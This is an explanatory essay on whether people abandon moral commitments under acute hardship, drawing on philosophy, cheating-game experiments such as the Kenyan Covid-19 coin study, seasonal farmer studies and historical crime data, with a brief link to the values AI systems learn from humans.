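# Why people may abandon moral commitments under acute hardship, and what this implies for values that machines take from humans

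## What it means to abandon a moral commitment, and how it is measured

A moral commitment is a rule or concern that a person accepts as binding and normally acts on even when it puts them at a disadvantage, such as telling the truth when a lie would benefit them, or not stealing. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have long asked what happens to these commitments when people suddenly lose their food, income or safety. Their answers depend a good deal on what they count as abandoning a commitment and how they try to detect it.

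In December 2014 Helen Johnson, a 47-year-old grandmother in Tarrant, Alabama, went to a Dollar General store with $1.25 to buy eggs for a household that had not eaten for two days. She was fifty cents short, so she put five eggs in her jacket pocket, where they broke. Staff stopped her before she reached the door and called the police. *Alabama police officer who caught grandmother stealing eggs* (Eleftheriou-Smith, 2014) reports that Johnson cried, apologised and tried to give the officer, William Stacy, her $1.25. Stacy bought her a carton of eggs. NPR's *Officer buys eggs for woman caught shoplifting to feed family* (2014) reports that she promised in return never to shoplift again.

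### Breach, revision and exemption

Johnson may still have believed that stealing was wrong when she took the eggs. If so, she committed a breach, because she broke a commitment she still held. If she had stopped believing it, or had come to give it less weight, her case was a revision. But perhaps the rule against stealing, properly understood, never covered taking a few eggs for toddlers who had gone two days without food. Her case would then be an exemption, and she would not have broken the rule.

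Most of what happened afterwards points to a breach. Johnson's apology, offer of money and promise would make little sense if she thought she had done nothing wrong. In WABC's *Alabama officer doesn't arrest woman caught stealing eggs; buys her food instead* (2014), she explained, "My mind must have snapped." But she expected to go to jail, and frightened people apologise to police officers whatever they believe. How she acted the next time she ran out of money would be better evidence.

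Thomas Aquinas gave the idea of exemption its classic form in the thirteenth century. In the article *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need*, he reasons that human law divides property among owners, but material goods exist to meet human needs, and human law cannot override that purpose. When a need is evident and urgent and there is no other remedy, a person may therefore take what belongs to someone else, openly or in secret, and this is not "properly speaking theft or robbery". However, a church ruling imposed three weeks' penance on anyone who stole food or clothing out of hunger or nakedness, which implied that they had sinned. Aquinas answered that the ruling dealt with cases where the need was not urgent. Whether a hungry person who takes bread commits a breach or is exempt therefore depends on how severe the hunger is.

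Aquinas's claim lets us hold both that theft is always wrong and that a starving man may take a loaf. In *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas*, Bierson and Sigourney (2023) defend it as more than a verbal trick. They argue that only this claim can accommodate our ordinary convictions about keeping and taking, and that any plausible theory of property has to recognise a basic sense in which things belong to those who need them. Johnson's case is borderline even on Aquinas's terms. The children were hungry, but a disability payment was due within days and, as it turned out, one phone call was enough to reach a man willing to pay for eggs.

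In 2016 Italy's highest court came close to Aquinas's view when it acquitted Roman Ostriakov, a homeless man, of theft because he had acted out of need. He had pocketed €4.07 worth of cheese and sausages in a Genoa supermarket in 2011, and a lower court had sentenced him to six months in prison and a €100 fine. The Local's *It's not a crime if hungry poor steal food, Italy says* (2016) reports that the appeal rested on a narrower point, that he was stopped before he left the shop. The ABA Journal's *Hungry man who stole cheese and hot dogs* adds that he had paid for some breadsticks. He may have been keeping the rule against stealing as far as his money allowed, or he may have wanted to look like an ordinary customer.

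Philosophers have had more trouble distinguishing breach from revision. They usually do it by asking what the person judges at the moment of acting. Someone who acts against a judgment they still hold shows weakness of will, or akrasia. If they held the judgment yesterday but no longer do, they have only changed their mind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008). R. M. Hare denied that akrasia ever happens. He held that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, and that a person who does so will act accordingly if they can. Anyone who takes the eggs therefore either could not help it or did not, in the full sense, think she ought to leave them. On this view, conduct under pressure always shows a person's real principles, unless the pressure was irresistible.

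The usual reply to Hare appeals to experience. J. L. Austin described calmly taking two portions of a dessert meant to be shared equally, without losing control of himself and possibly against his principles. People do seem to act like this, and Donald Davidson thought it absolutely certain that they do. Hare's view still has some value as advice to anyone collecting data, since acting on a principle often requires sacrifices that professing it does not.

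Richard Holton thinks that temptation normally works by changing a person's judgment, so that a smoker who lights up has usually decided, for the moment, that one more cigarette is fine. As Liberman explains Holton's view in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), people foresee that they will probably give in. Because they want to think well of themselves, they are uncomfortable expecting to do something they believe they should not do, so they drop that belief. If hunger works the same way, many apparent breaches of a commitment involve a brief change of judgment that the person reverses after a meal. Alison McIntyre thinks it is generally more rational to give in while staying clear about one's reasons than to talk oneself into a different judgment. An observer who sees only the act cannot tell whether the person changed their judgment or acted against it.

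An observer can try to tell a breach, a revision and an exemption apart by waiting to see how people behave. People who have committed a breach tend to hide it, regret it or try to make it good, and one would expect them to return to the rule when the hardship ends. After a revision, the new conduct should outlast the hardship, and the person's stated opinions should change with it. A person acting under an exemption has no reason for guilt, can say why the case is special, and will keep following the rule everywhere else. These are tendencies, and a clever enough excuse can pass for an exemption. The distinction matters because each case supports a different conclusion about how robust the value is. In a breach, the person still holds the value but failed to act on it, so restoring their income might well restore their behaviour. In a revision, the value itself changed. An exemption is no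 evidence of fragility, so a researcher who simply counts thefts in a hungry town will make its people look less principled than they are.

The question has come up in AI because developers build systems that learn from human text, choices and judgements. Some writers have asked whether people's conduct under hardship makes them a poor source of values for machines.

### Acute and chronic hardship

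Johnson's family was poor before that week. They slept on mattresses on the floor, and Stacy had seen the condition of the home on an earlier call. This was chronic hardship, which lasts long enough that people know about it and arrange their lives around it. Then a $120 welfare cheque went missing in the post. Acute hardship is a sudden or severe loss of food, income or safety, and it does most damage where chronic hardship has already used up the savings that would have absorbed it. A farmer's lean season falls between the two, since the shortage may be severe but it comes every year and people can prepare for it.

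Findings about chronic hardship do not carry over to acute hardship. Elbæk, Mitkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality*, analysed a survey of 50,396 people in 67 countries who had placed themselves on an eleven-step ladder of money, education and jobs. Those who put themselves lower described morality as more central to who they were and said they would give more of a hypothetical sum to charity. The associations were weak. A person one standard deviation lower on the ladder scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on moral identity. Still, the results count against the assumption that poorer people hold weaker commitments. But the ladder measures how people see their standing, which may not match their income, and the survey recorded what people said about themselves, not how they acted when keeping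 a moral rule meant going without food.

Sudden shocks also make the effect of hardship easier to isolate. Poor and rich people differ in upbringing, schooling, neighbourhood and much else, any of which might affect how they behave. Researchers studying a shock can instead compare the same population before and after it, which removes most of those differences.

### The cheating game

Real thefts and frauds are hard to count because people conceal them. Many economists therefore use a cheating game, an experiment in which people can lie unseen for money. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008), in *Lies in Disguise*, introduced the standard version with students in Zurich. Each student rolled a die in private and reported the first roll. Reporting a one to a five paid that number of Swiss francs, and reporting a six paid nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and invited the students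 to roll again as often as they liked, so the number left showing on the die did not reveal the first roll.

Nobody could catch an individual liar this way, but honest reports from a large group would spread evenly over the six numbers, so researchers can estimate how much lying there was from the departure from that pattern. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi estimated that 39% of the students were honest and about 20% lied to claim the maximum. Roughly another 20% lied but claimed less than the maximum. The researchers suggest that these partial liars wanted both the money and a favourable picture of themselves.

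In a coin game run in Kenya for *Hitting Rock Bottom* (Alfonsi, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), participants chose heads or tails in their minds, saw how five coins had landed, and only then reported their choice. They earned money for each coin that showed the side they reported. Honest players would report the better-paying side 50% of the time. At the lowest stakes, 71.2% of participants reported it.

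Suppose 1,000 people produce that result. About 500 of them really had chosen the better-paying side and had no reason to lie. The group made 712 winning reports, so 212 must have come from the 500 people who had lost, and 212 out of 500 is 42.4%. Luck alone separated winners from losers, so presumably the same share of the winners would have lied had they lost. That makes 42.4% the estimated cheating rate for the group. In general, if *w* is the percentage of winning reports:

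estimated cheating rate = 2 × (*w* − 50%)

Only 212 of the 1,000 (21.2%) actually told a lie. In *True lies*, Hugh-Jones (2019) stresses that the proportion of lies told differs from the proportion of liars, and that researchers really care about the proportion of liars.

The doubling rule assumes that nobody lies to their own loss, but Barron (2019), in *Lying to appear honest*, found that some people do. In Barron's experiment, 100 people in Berlin each rolled two dice, one worth €2 a point and the other ten cents a point. For the low-value die, 63% of the reports fell in the lower half of the payoffs, compared with the 50% expected from honest reporting. The most common pattern was a high number on the high-value die and a low one on the low-value die, as if people were giving up a little money to appear honest. Lies of this kind hide some of the profitable ones. If 50 of the 500 winners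 in the example above had reported a loss, the 712 winning reports would have to include 262 liars, and the true rate would be 52.4%. The rule therefore tends to underestimate lying. The error is probably small in a game with a single report and real money at stake, because people can't use a lie that loses them money to hide a more profitable one.

Chance is a bigger problem in groups much smaller than the Kenyan sample, which had 5,664 people. The documentation for *truelies*, a software package that applies Hugh-Jones's method, gives an example in which 33 of 50 people report heads for a reward. The best estimate is that about 31% are liars, but the 95% interval runs from 6% to 55%. A study of that size could not distinguish a mostly honest group from a mostly dishonest one.

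Even in a large sample, no one can identify an individual liar from a single report, because any winner may have been lucky. This protects participants and encourages them to behave naturally. But the game alone cannot distinguish breach from revision or exemption, because a person who lies and feels ashamed sends in the same report as one who thinks that taking a little from a research budget wrongs nobody. To tell these apart, researchers also have to ask about attitudes or run the game again when times improve.

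The game captures a commitment in the sense that matters here, because honesty costs the players money and many are honest anyway. In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined data from 90 papers and more than 44,000 participants, and found that people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Alfonsi and colleagues also cite studies in which lying in such games predicted fare-dodging on public transport and corrupt behaviour by civil servants.

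### The dictator game and effect sizes

The main measure of generosity is the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything. Across the experiments pooled in *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), 64% of players gave something, and the average gift was about 28% of the money.

A gift in this game cannot be a bargaining move, because the stranger can neither refuse it nor pay it back. It is evidence that the giver cares about the stranger, about sharing as a rule, or about looking decent to themselves or the experimenter, but it doesn't show which. In one experiment, players first earned the money in a quiz and nobody could trace their choices, and more than nine in ten kept all of it. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked Engel's data and found that people give less when the rules also allow them to take money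 from the stranger, an effect Engel had reported as statistically insignificant. The way experimenters assign roles also makes a difference. Grech et al. separate studies in which half the participants are dictators from those in which everyone both gives and receives, or everyone decides but only half the decisions count. Their analysis suggests that mixing these designs has probably distorted earlier comparisons.

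Hardship makes it even harder to judge from a gift how much the giver cares. Five dollars is a larger sacrifice for someone who has not eaten, so a hungry player may give less while caring just as much as before.

Because studies differ in their games, stakes and currencies, researchers who pool them need a common unit. One such unit is the effect size g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individuals vary. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Are Women More Generous Than Men* (Bilén, Dreber and Johannesson, 2020) found that women gave 4 percentage points more than men in dictator games, a difference of 0.16 on the closely related scale d. This implies a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so a medium effect of hardship on giving would be a gap of about 12 points.

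## How lost income raises the price of honesty

Refusing to lie for five dollars, like giving five dollars away, is a larger sacrifice for someone who has not eaten. Economists use this point to argue that people who lose their income may start to lie even if they care about honesty as much as before, because they now need the money more.

### When a lie pays

Alfonsi and colleagues, who ran the coin game in Kenya, write the argument as an inequality. A person cheats when

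U(Y + B) − U(Y) ≥ C(τ, L)

Here Y is the person's income and B is the money they would gain by lying. U is utility, a measure of how much good a given amount of money does them, so the left side is how much the extra money would benefit them. The right side, C, is the distress that lying would cause them, such as guilt or shame. It rises with τ (tau), their attachment to honesty, and falls with L, the share of other people they believe are cheating.

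Economists usually assume that utility is concave, meaning each extra shilling does a person less good than the one before. The same gain therefore matters more to someone with a low income. The natural logarithm, ln, is a simple concave function that illustrates this. Households in the Kenyan sample earned roughly 130 shillings a day per person on average, and the smallest lie in the game was worth 40 shillings. At an income of 130, that lie raises utility by ln 170 − ln 130, or 0.27. If income falls by 51%, to 64, the same lie raises utility by ln 104 − ln 64, or 0.49. Someone for whom lying itself lowers utility by 0.35 will be honest at an income of 130 and cheat at 64, with the switch at about 95 shillings.

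This person values honesty as much as before and thinks no worse of their neighbours, so the lie breaks their values without changing them, and restoring their income should restore their honesty. But the model also implies that their honesty always had a price. At the old income of 130 shillings, they would have lied for 120 shillings, since that lie is worth 0.65 to them. C would have to be infinite for no sum to tempt a person.

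Nobody can observe C directly, so the model is easy to fit to almost any result. If cheating rises in a crisis, an economist can attribute it to lower incomes or to weaker scruples. Still, the model makes some predictions that could fail. Larger stakes and lower incomes should each produce more cheating. In the logarithmic version, only the ratio of the gain to the income matters, because ln(Y + B) − ln Y equals ln(1 + B/Y). Halving someone's income should therefore have exactly the same effect as doubling the stakes.

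Before the Kenyan study, most cheating experiments had contradicted the first prediction, finding that larger stakes did not meaningfully change how much people cheated. But the participants were typically university students in rich countries, and probably few of them needed the money.

### Kenya before and during Covid-19

Researchers had surveyed the Kenyan players for about twenty years, since the players were children in a deworming programme or a scholarship programme for girls. Their average age was 34, and about half lived in towns. Nearly two decades before the pandemic, the researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of two interview waves. The first wave ended in February 2020. Lockdown delayed the second, which ran from October 2020 to October 2021. Chance therefore decided whether each person played the coin game before or during the crisis.

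During the crisis, median monthly earnings per person in these households fell by 51%, from 2,000 shillings to 984, and average earnings fell by 38%. Fewer people had any savings. Half of those interviewed during the crisis had worried about food in the previous week.

The game had three levels of temptation. A player earned 40 shillings for each of five coins that matched their report. When all five coins showed the same side, one answer paid 200 shillings and the other paid nothing, so a lie was worth 200. When four showed the same side, the answers paid 160 and 40, so a lie was worth 120. When three did, they paid 120 and 80, so a lie was worth 40. The software chose the level at random. The estimated cheating rates were as follows.

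| Gain from lying | Before the crisis | During the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| 40 shillings | 29% | 55% |
| 120 shillings | 45% | 75% |
| 200 shillings | 56% | 86% |

Across all three stakes, cheating rose from 43% to 72%. Slightly fewer people took part in the second wave (80.9%, against 84.8% in the first), but this can't explain the increase, which is at least 26 percentage points even under the most extreme assumptions about how the missing people would have played.

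People cheated more when the stakes were higher, and more still when their incomes fell, as the model predicts. Poorer people also cheated more than richer people within each wave. This is compatible with the survey of 67 countries in which people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder described morality as more central to who they were. If the model is right, a poor person can value honesty as much as a rich one, or more, and still lie more often when a day's earnings are at stake.

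The logarithmic version fits the results less well. It predicts that halving incomes has the same effect as doubling the stakes, which, judging by the pre-crisis rates, would have raised cheating at the lowest stake from 29% to a little under 40%. Median earnings did halve in the crisis, but cheating at that stake rose to 55%. Before the crisis, about the same increase, from 29% to 56%, occurred when the gain was multiplied by five, from 40 to 200 shillings.

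People may have cheated more because lying also came to bother them less, or because money matters even more to people who are short of it than logarithmic utility implies. Suppose that utility is −1/Y, where Y is income, which is also concave but bends more sharply. Gaining 40 shillings by lying at an income of 64 then adds 0.0060 to utility, while gaining 200 shillings at an income of 130 adds only 0.0047. Halving incomes would therefore increase the temptation to lie more than a fivefold rise in stakes would, even if nobody's scruples changed. So we cannot tell from the size of the effect whether people's commitment to honesty weakened.

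Cheating held steady at around 43% for the year before the pandemic. It was about 65% in the last three months of 2020, 76% in the first three months of 2021, 87% in the next three, and above 90% from July 2021 until interviewing ended that October. A single fall in income would produce a jump and then a plateau, so something must have kept changing. Incomes may have kept falling, or families may have used up their savings. Alfonsi and colleagues favour a third possibility, that people gradually noticed others cheating and felt less ashamed of doing it themselves, but did not measure what people believed about others.

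The Kenyan study also did not track incomes while cheating rose. It measured earnings during the crisis only once, in a phone survey in early to mid-2020, months before the same people played the game. A separate study in neighbouring Uganda found that two years later, skilled workers still earned 34% less than their previous trend, and unskilled workers 45% less. If Kenyan earnings stayed similarly low without falling further, the later part of the rise in cheating must have come from shrinking savings or from cheating becoming psychologically easier.

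The rise could also reflect differences between people who played early and those who played late, since people who were hard to find were presumably interviewed later. But the same would have been true of the first wave, in which cheating did not rise over time.

### Was it the money?

A pandemic changes much more than income, so Alfonsi and colleagues checked whether cheating rose most where people lost the most money. Earnings fell more than twice as much in towns as in the countryside, where many families could rely on their own crops. Cheating rose by 38 percentage points in towns and 19 in the countryside. Rural people, who were poorer, had cheated more than townspeople before the pandemic, but townspeople cheated more during it. The pattern was much the same when the researchers sorted people by where they had lived before the pandemic, so migration out of towns does not explain it.

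The researchers also ran a small experiment inside the survey. Shortly before the game, they asked a random group of players about their savings and borrowing, which would have brought money worries to mind. These questions raised cheating by about six percentage points in the crisis but did not increase it in normal times. This would suggest that people used their hardship to justify cheating, but the evidence is weak. The researchers tested several kinds of reminder, which made a chance finding more likely, and the effect was no longer statistically significant after correction for this. Alfonsi and colleagues also advise caution about the result.

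They went on to test several rival explanations:

- **Health.** People in the second wave reported health as good as people in the first, or slightly better, and those in poor health did not cheat more.
- **Politics.** During the crisis people were less satisfied with the government and more willing to call bribes acceptable. But people who held these views did not cheat more than others, and asking about politics before the game had no clear effect.
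- **Religion.** Church attendance fell, though people called religion as important as before. Neither attendance nor stated importance predicted cheating.
- **Confusion.** Players in the second wave might have understood better how to cheat. But only 16 people in the whole sample said they had not fully understood the rules, and cheating was unrelated to schooling or to scores on a reasoning test.

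Frustration at being shut indoors is also an unlikely cause, because the second wave began only after the government had lifted the lockdown.

These checks make each rival explanation less plausible. But because they only compare people who were ill, disillusioned or irreligious with their neighbours, they would miss a change that affected everybody at once. If Kenyans in general came to feel that everyone was out for themselves, even a person with no particular views on bribery might have cheated more. The contrast between town and countryside helps, since it matches the pattern of lost income. However, city life also changed more in other ways, with more disruption to work and daily contact, and the study cannot fully separate these changes from the loss of income.

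Random assignment made the two waves alike before the pandemic, but income was not the only difference between them afterwards. Everyone in the second wave had lived through the whole pandemic, including the fear of illness and the disruption of family life. The study also covers only one crisis in one country. With 5,664 players, chance almost certainly did not produce the difference between the waves, but this doesn't show that people in another country would react to a recession in the same way.

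The interviews ended when cheating was at its peak. Cheating should have fallen again once earnings recovered if the simple model is right and people still held the commitment they were breaching. It should have stayed high if they had come to care less about honesty or had grown used to seeing others lie. Alfonsi and colleagues say that widespread cheating could outlast the crisis, but they call this speculative. A third wave of the game in better times would test whether it does.

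### Farmers before and after the harvest

Two teams, each unaware of the other, studied farmers in the same weeks of 2017 and found no effect of low income on cheating. Farmers who grow a single crop are poor before the harvest and better off after it, so the teams could compare behaviour across the two seasons without waiting for a disaster.

In *Poverty Negates the Impact of Social Norms on Cheating*, Boonmanunt, Kajackaite and Meier (2020) ran an experiment with 568 rice farmers from 48 villages in north-eastern Thailand. Half the farmers played a cheating game in September, before the harvest, and the other half, from different villages in the same area, played it in December, after the harvest. Household income in the month of the game was 73% lower for the group that played before the harvest. Each farmer drew a slip of paper numbered from 1 to 10, put it back and reported the number,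 earning 10 baht for each point. Honest reports would average 5.5, but the farmers' reports averaged 6.61 before the harvest and 6.64 after it, so they lied to about the same extent in both seasons.

The Thai sample was large enough to make this a serious challenge to the Kenyan result. If every liar claimed a ten, a rise in cheating as large as Kenya's would have raised the average by about 1.3 points. The actual difference between the seasons was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.6. If many liars claimed only a little more than they drew, the same rise would have moved the average less and been harder to detect. Even so, an effect as large as Kenya's would probably have been visible, though an effect of a few percentage points would not.

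The Guatemalan study gives weaker evidence on this question. For *The effects of scarcity on cheating and in-group favoritism* (2019), Aksoy and Palma visited an isolated coffee-growing village in September, before the harvest, and again in December, during it. The same 109 people played the Zurich die game on both visits, for about a dollar per point, except that a six paid nothing. Palma (2019) reports in *Scammers don't cheat because they need the money* that about 85% of players claimed one of the three best-paying numbers on each visit, compared with the 50% expected if everyone were honest. AgriLife Today's *Cheater, cheater* (2019) gives the figure as about 90%.

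By the doubling rule, 85% means that about 70% of the villagers were already cheating during the harvest. An increase as large as Kenya's would have required almost everyone to cheat. The model helps explain why cheating was so common even in good times. The villagers earned about $3 a day on average, and a lie could bring in as much as $5. When the gain already outweighs most people's reluctance to lie, making them poorer cannot increase cheating much.

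Palma goes much further, arguing from this study and the Thai one that cheating depends far more on a person's ethics than on wealth, and suggesting that some people may be born with a propensity to cheat. The results do not support claims this strong. A group's average can stay the same across two seasons for many reasons, including a lack of room to rise. A fixed trait is also hard to reconcile with the Kenyan data, in which random assignment to a larger stake nearly doubled the cheating rate. Palma does caution that the Guatemalan work was a single study in one country.

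#### Lying for neighbours and strangers

The villagers in Guatemala also rolled the die on behalf of other people, and here the season did make a difference when the money went to a stranger from outside the village. They claimed high numbers about 50% of the time during the harvest, as honest players would, and about 70% in the lean season. When the money went to someone from their own village, the figures were 73% during the harvest and 75% in the lean season.

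During the harvest, the villagers favoured members of their own group over outsiders, but in the lean season they lied for both almost equally. Aksoy and Palma found the same pattern in a dictator game, where favouring a neighbour cost the players money but required no lie. Palma's explanation is that shortage made the villagers more sympathetic to strangers.

Villagers lied more for strangers in the lean season, but not for their neighbours. This is hard to reconcile with the expectation that hardship narrows people's concern for others. The simple economic model does not explain it either, since players gained nothing by lying for a stranger. If lying in general had become easier, they should also have lied more for their neighbours. Increased sympathy fits better, but the lean-season visit always came first, so experience with the games may have changed how villagers treated strangers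 by December. A study that visited half the villagers in the opposite order could settle this.

#### Reminders of a norm

Boonmanunt and colleagues also tried to reduce cheating by telling some of the farmers, before the game, that most farmers in the province found cheating for one's own benefit unacceptable. This reminded them of a social norm, a rule people follow partly because they believe others follow it and expect them to do the same. After the harvest, the reminder lowered the average report from 6.64 to 5.96, a level statistically indistinguishable from honest play. Before the harvest, it lowered the average only from 6.61 to 6.31, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

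*Poverty does not lead to cheating for money* concludes that poverty cancels the effect of the reminder, either because farmers short of money had less attention to spare for it or because they could not afford to follow it. The paper recommends running such campaigns when people have money. The evidence that poverty cancels the effect is thin. The reminder lowered the average by 0.30 points in one season and 0.68 in the other. With about 140 farmers in each group, the difference between the two effects could easily have arisen by chance, so the reminder may have worked about equally well in both seasons.

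In *Seasonal Scarcity and Sharing Norms*, Bartoš had the same subsistence farmers in Afghanistan play sharing games in the lean season and after the harvest. The farmers were equally willing to share in both seasons, but they did less to enforce sharing by others in the lean season. Seasonal hardship may thus weaken the pressure people put on each other without changing their own conduct.

### Why a lean season might differ from a crisis

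Alfonsi and colleagues reconcile their results with the farmer studies by arguing that farmers can predict a lean season and prepare for it, while nobody prepared for Covid-19. Their data offer some support, since cheating among farming households in the Kenyan sample stayed level through the seasons of the year before the pandemic. These households played the same game for the same stakes as everyone else, and unlike the Guatemalan villagers, they had plenty of room to cheat more.

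The size of the income loss cannot explain why the two results differ, because the Thai farmers' income was 73% lower before the harvest, while the Kenyans' median earnings fell by only 51%. But income is probably the wrong thing to compare, because the model depends on how badly a person needs more money, and that is affected by savings and stored food as well as current earnings. The Thai farmers ate their own rice. Only one of them named the month of the experiment as the hardest for food, and they reported about as much stress before the harvest as after it. Three-quarters had some form of savings even in the lean season. Their standard of living apparently did not collapse with their earnings. If so, the model would predict little extra cheating, and the Thai result is not evidence against it.

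The Guatemalan villagers knew the shortage was coming but had little means of preparing for it. They had no banks or credit, and according to Palma they could not make their harvest earnings last much beyond the season. If predictability matters only because it lets people save, they should have cheated more in the lean months. They did not, but most of them were cheating already, so this is a poor test.

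It is also possible that an expected shortage does less moral damage even when people go short, perhaps because it gives them no new excuse and no reason to think the usual rules have lapsed. But the Kenyan crisis suggests that surprise is not the whole explanation, because cheating was lowest in the first months of the second wave and rose as the hardship became familiar. If the shock itself had driven people to lie, the effect would probably have faded as they adjusted. A better explanation is that cheating increases when hardship outlasts whatever people had to fall back on. Most families plan to make it through a lean season, and they know roughly when it will end, whereas the Kenyans did not know how long their crisis would last.

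No study has yet compared an expected loss of income with an unexpected one of the same size and length among similar people. The claim that unexpected losses have a distinct effect therefore rests on comparisons across different countries, games and kinds of hardship. Laboratory studies that took money away from students have given mixed results.

### Theft in hard years

Unlike lying to a researcher about a coin, stealing harms someone in particular and risks punishment, so stronger commitments and fear of the law might hold people back. Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, on which the model of cheating draws, treats theft as a choice between legal and illegal ways of making a living. In this theory, theft becomes relatively more attractive when wages fall, unless the expected punishment rises too.

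Poverty and crime often go together, but this does not show that poverty causes crime. Crime can make a district poor by driving out business, and bad government can cause both. Historians of crime have avoided this problem by studying income losses that had natural causes.

#### Rye in Bavaria

In 1840s Bavaria, poor families spent about 80% of their budgets on food, and most of them lived on rye. Mehlum, Miguel and Torvik (2005), in *Poverty and crime in 19th century Germany*, compared rye prices with police records from 1835 to 1861. Crime could itself affect prices. Protesters sometimes destroyed grain stores, for example, which would have made rye more expensive. The researchers therefore used rainfall, because heavy rain ruined the rye harvest and raised the price but was unaffected by crime. They estimated how much of each year's price could be explained by rain in that year and the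 two before it, then tested whether crime followed that part of the price.

Based on price changes caused by rain, a rise of one standard deviation in the price of rye increased property crime by 8%. Directly comparing prices and crime would have given an estimate twice as large, so something other than poverty probably explained much of the apparent effect. Rain might also have affected crime in other ways, by flooding the roads that police used or worsening people's moods. But the result held when the researchers used only rain from earlier years, which could still affect the price of bread but not the state of the roads.

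Mehlum and colleagues call the effect moderate, and it is small compared with the Kenyan one. Their estimates imply that the price of rye had to rise by about 40% to produce that 8% increase. They had only 25 yearly observations and a single rye price for the whole kingdom, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Most of the property crime in these records was theft of wood, charcoal and turf, apparently by people who needed fuel, though the category also includes armed robbery and embezzlement. Some of those who took fuel may have thought, as Aquinas did of food, that taking what they urgently needed was not really theft. The police counted them as thieves either way, so the records don't show whether a person abandoned a commitment not to steal or believed it didn't apply.

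#### Vines in France

Phylloxera, a nearly microscopic aphid that feeds on vine roots, reached southern France from North America in 1863 and eventually destroyed about 40% of the country's vineyards. *Stealing to Survive?* (Bignon, Caroli and Galbiati, 2014) combines data on its spread with court and police statistics for the French départements, or administrative districts, from 1826 to 1936. The aphid, carried by the wind or on plants and goods, reached different districts in different years, so the researchers could compare districts that had just lost their vines with others that still had them. The aphid provided a better test of how lost income affects crime than heavy rain did, because it was unlikely to make criminals harder to catch.

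Wine production fell by an average of 35% in districts that the insect had fully overrun. Scarcity would normally have raised the price of wine and offset some of the loss, but the government let in more imports and allowed growers to sell drinks made from raisins or pressed grape skins, which held prices down. Much of the land was unsuited to other crops. In some districts local credit partly collapsed, so growers could not borrow to cover their losses, and charities for the poor were also struggling. Savings and foresight could do little to ease this kind of hardship, and few growers expected it. Some refused to believe that the insect would attack vines they had looked after well.

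Property crime rose substantially in the affected districts, which agrees with the Kenyan evidence. Because the insect reached different places at different times, no single national event can explain the increase. These were also real offences that could send people to prison, which makes them more serious than cheating in a game.

#### Why violence fell

In both Bavaria and France, violent crime fell in the hard years. If hardship weakened people's moral restraint in general, violence should have risen along with theft. Its fall suggests that people stole because they needed things, and that their other commitments remained largely in place.

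However, violence may have fallen because people drank less, so the fall does not show that hunger made anyone gentler. In Bavaria, a higher price of rye raised the price of beer, which normally took about a tenth of household income. Mehlum and colleagues suggest that people therefore drank less and fought less. In their own *Poverty and crime in 19th century Germany*, Traxler and Burhop (2010) tested this idea with Prussian records from 1882 to 1910 and also found more property crime and less violence when rye was expensive. The effect on violence disappeared once they accounted for beer consumption. The Economic History Society's *France's Nineteenth Century Wine Crisis* likewise attributes the fall in French violence to people drinking less.

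Hardship does sometimes lead to violence. Bignon and colleagues cite research from rural Tanzania by Edward Miguel, who also worked on the Bavarian and Kenyan studies. He found that villagers killed more "witches", mostly old women, in years of flood or drought. It is less obvious what these killers gained than what thieves gain. A model of individual need explains the killings poorly unless they left the victims' families with fewer people to feed or the killers believed that witches had caused the disaster.

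Theft has also risen with hardship in more recent settings. In Madagascar in 2002, a disputed presidential election led to a cut in fuel supplies that sharply increased poverty, and crop thefts rose. Bignon and colleagues also report a consensus among studies that modern unemployment raises property crime slightly. Alfonsi and colleagues cite *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?* (2022), Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith's study of young Americans who had lost their disability benefits, as evidence that economic hardship leads people into crime.

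## What hunger and money worries do to attention and judgement

In the economic model of cheating, people who lose their income still weigh a lie against their dislike of lying. Psychologists have proposed that hardship could also lead to wrongdoing by taking up people's attention. Someone preoccupied with an overdue bill or an empty stomach may not think about honesty at all, or may lack the concentration to resist an impulse. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir set out the best-known version of this idea, scarcity theory, in their book *Scarcity* (2013).

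### Scarcity theory

The theory starts from the claim that a shortage captures attention. People who have too little money keep thinking about it, whether or not they want to. This can help them, for example by making them better at remembering prices, but it also makes them overlook other concerns, an effect known as tunnelling. A borrower who needs cash by Friday may take out a payday loan without noticing the interest rate.

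Constant worry also uses up mental capacity, which leaves less for reasoning and self-control. People in this state rely more on habit and impulse, and they prefer what helps now to what would help later. Mullainathan and Shafir think any kind of shortage, including a shortage of time, can do this to anyone. On their account, poor people make decisions that hurt them because of their situation, not their character.

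The theory is mainly about borrowing and budgeting, but other researchers have extended it to moral conduct. If hardship can make people overlook a moral rule as it can an interest rate, a hungry person might take food without thinking of the shopkeeper's loss. That person would be breaking a commitment they still held. Unlike in the cases philosophers usually describe, they would neither act against their judgement nor change it, because they would never consult it. Helen Johnson's remark in Alabama that her mind must have snapped fits this description, as does her remorse afterwards.

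However, the theory does not settle whether preoccupied people will lie more or less. If people use self-control to hold back an impulse to lie, a loss of mental capacity should make them lie more. If they tell the truth out of habit and have to stop and think before they lie, the same loss should make them lie less. The effect of tunnelling is equally unclear, since a preoccupied person may overlook either the rule or the chance to break it.

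### Which findings have held up

Most of the direct evidence for tunnelling comes from a 2012 paper by Anuj Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir. In its best-known experiment, players of a computer game fired blueberries at targets. "Rich" players had 15 shots on each level and "poor" players had three. The poor players aimed for longer and scored more per shot (2.31 points against 1.67), which the researchers took as a sign of greater focus. When players could borrow shots from later levels at 100% interest, the poor players borrowed a much larger share of their budget and did worse as a result. The researchers interpreted this borrowing as neglect of the future.

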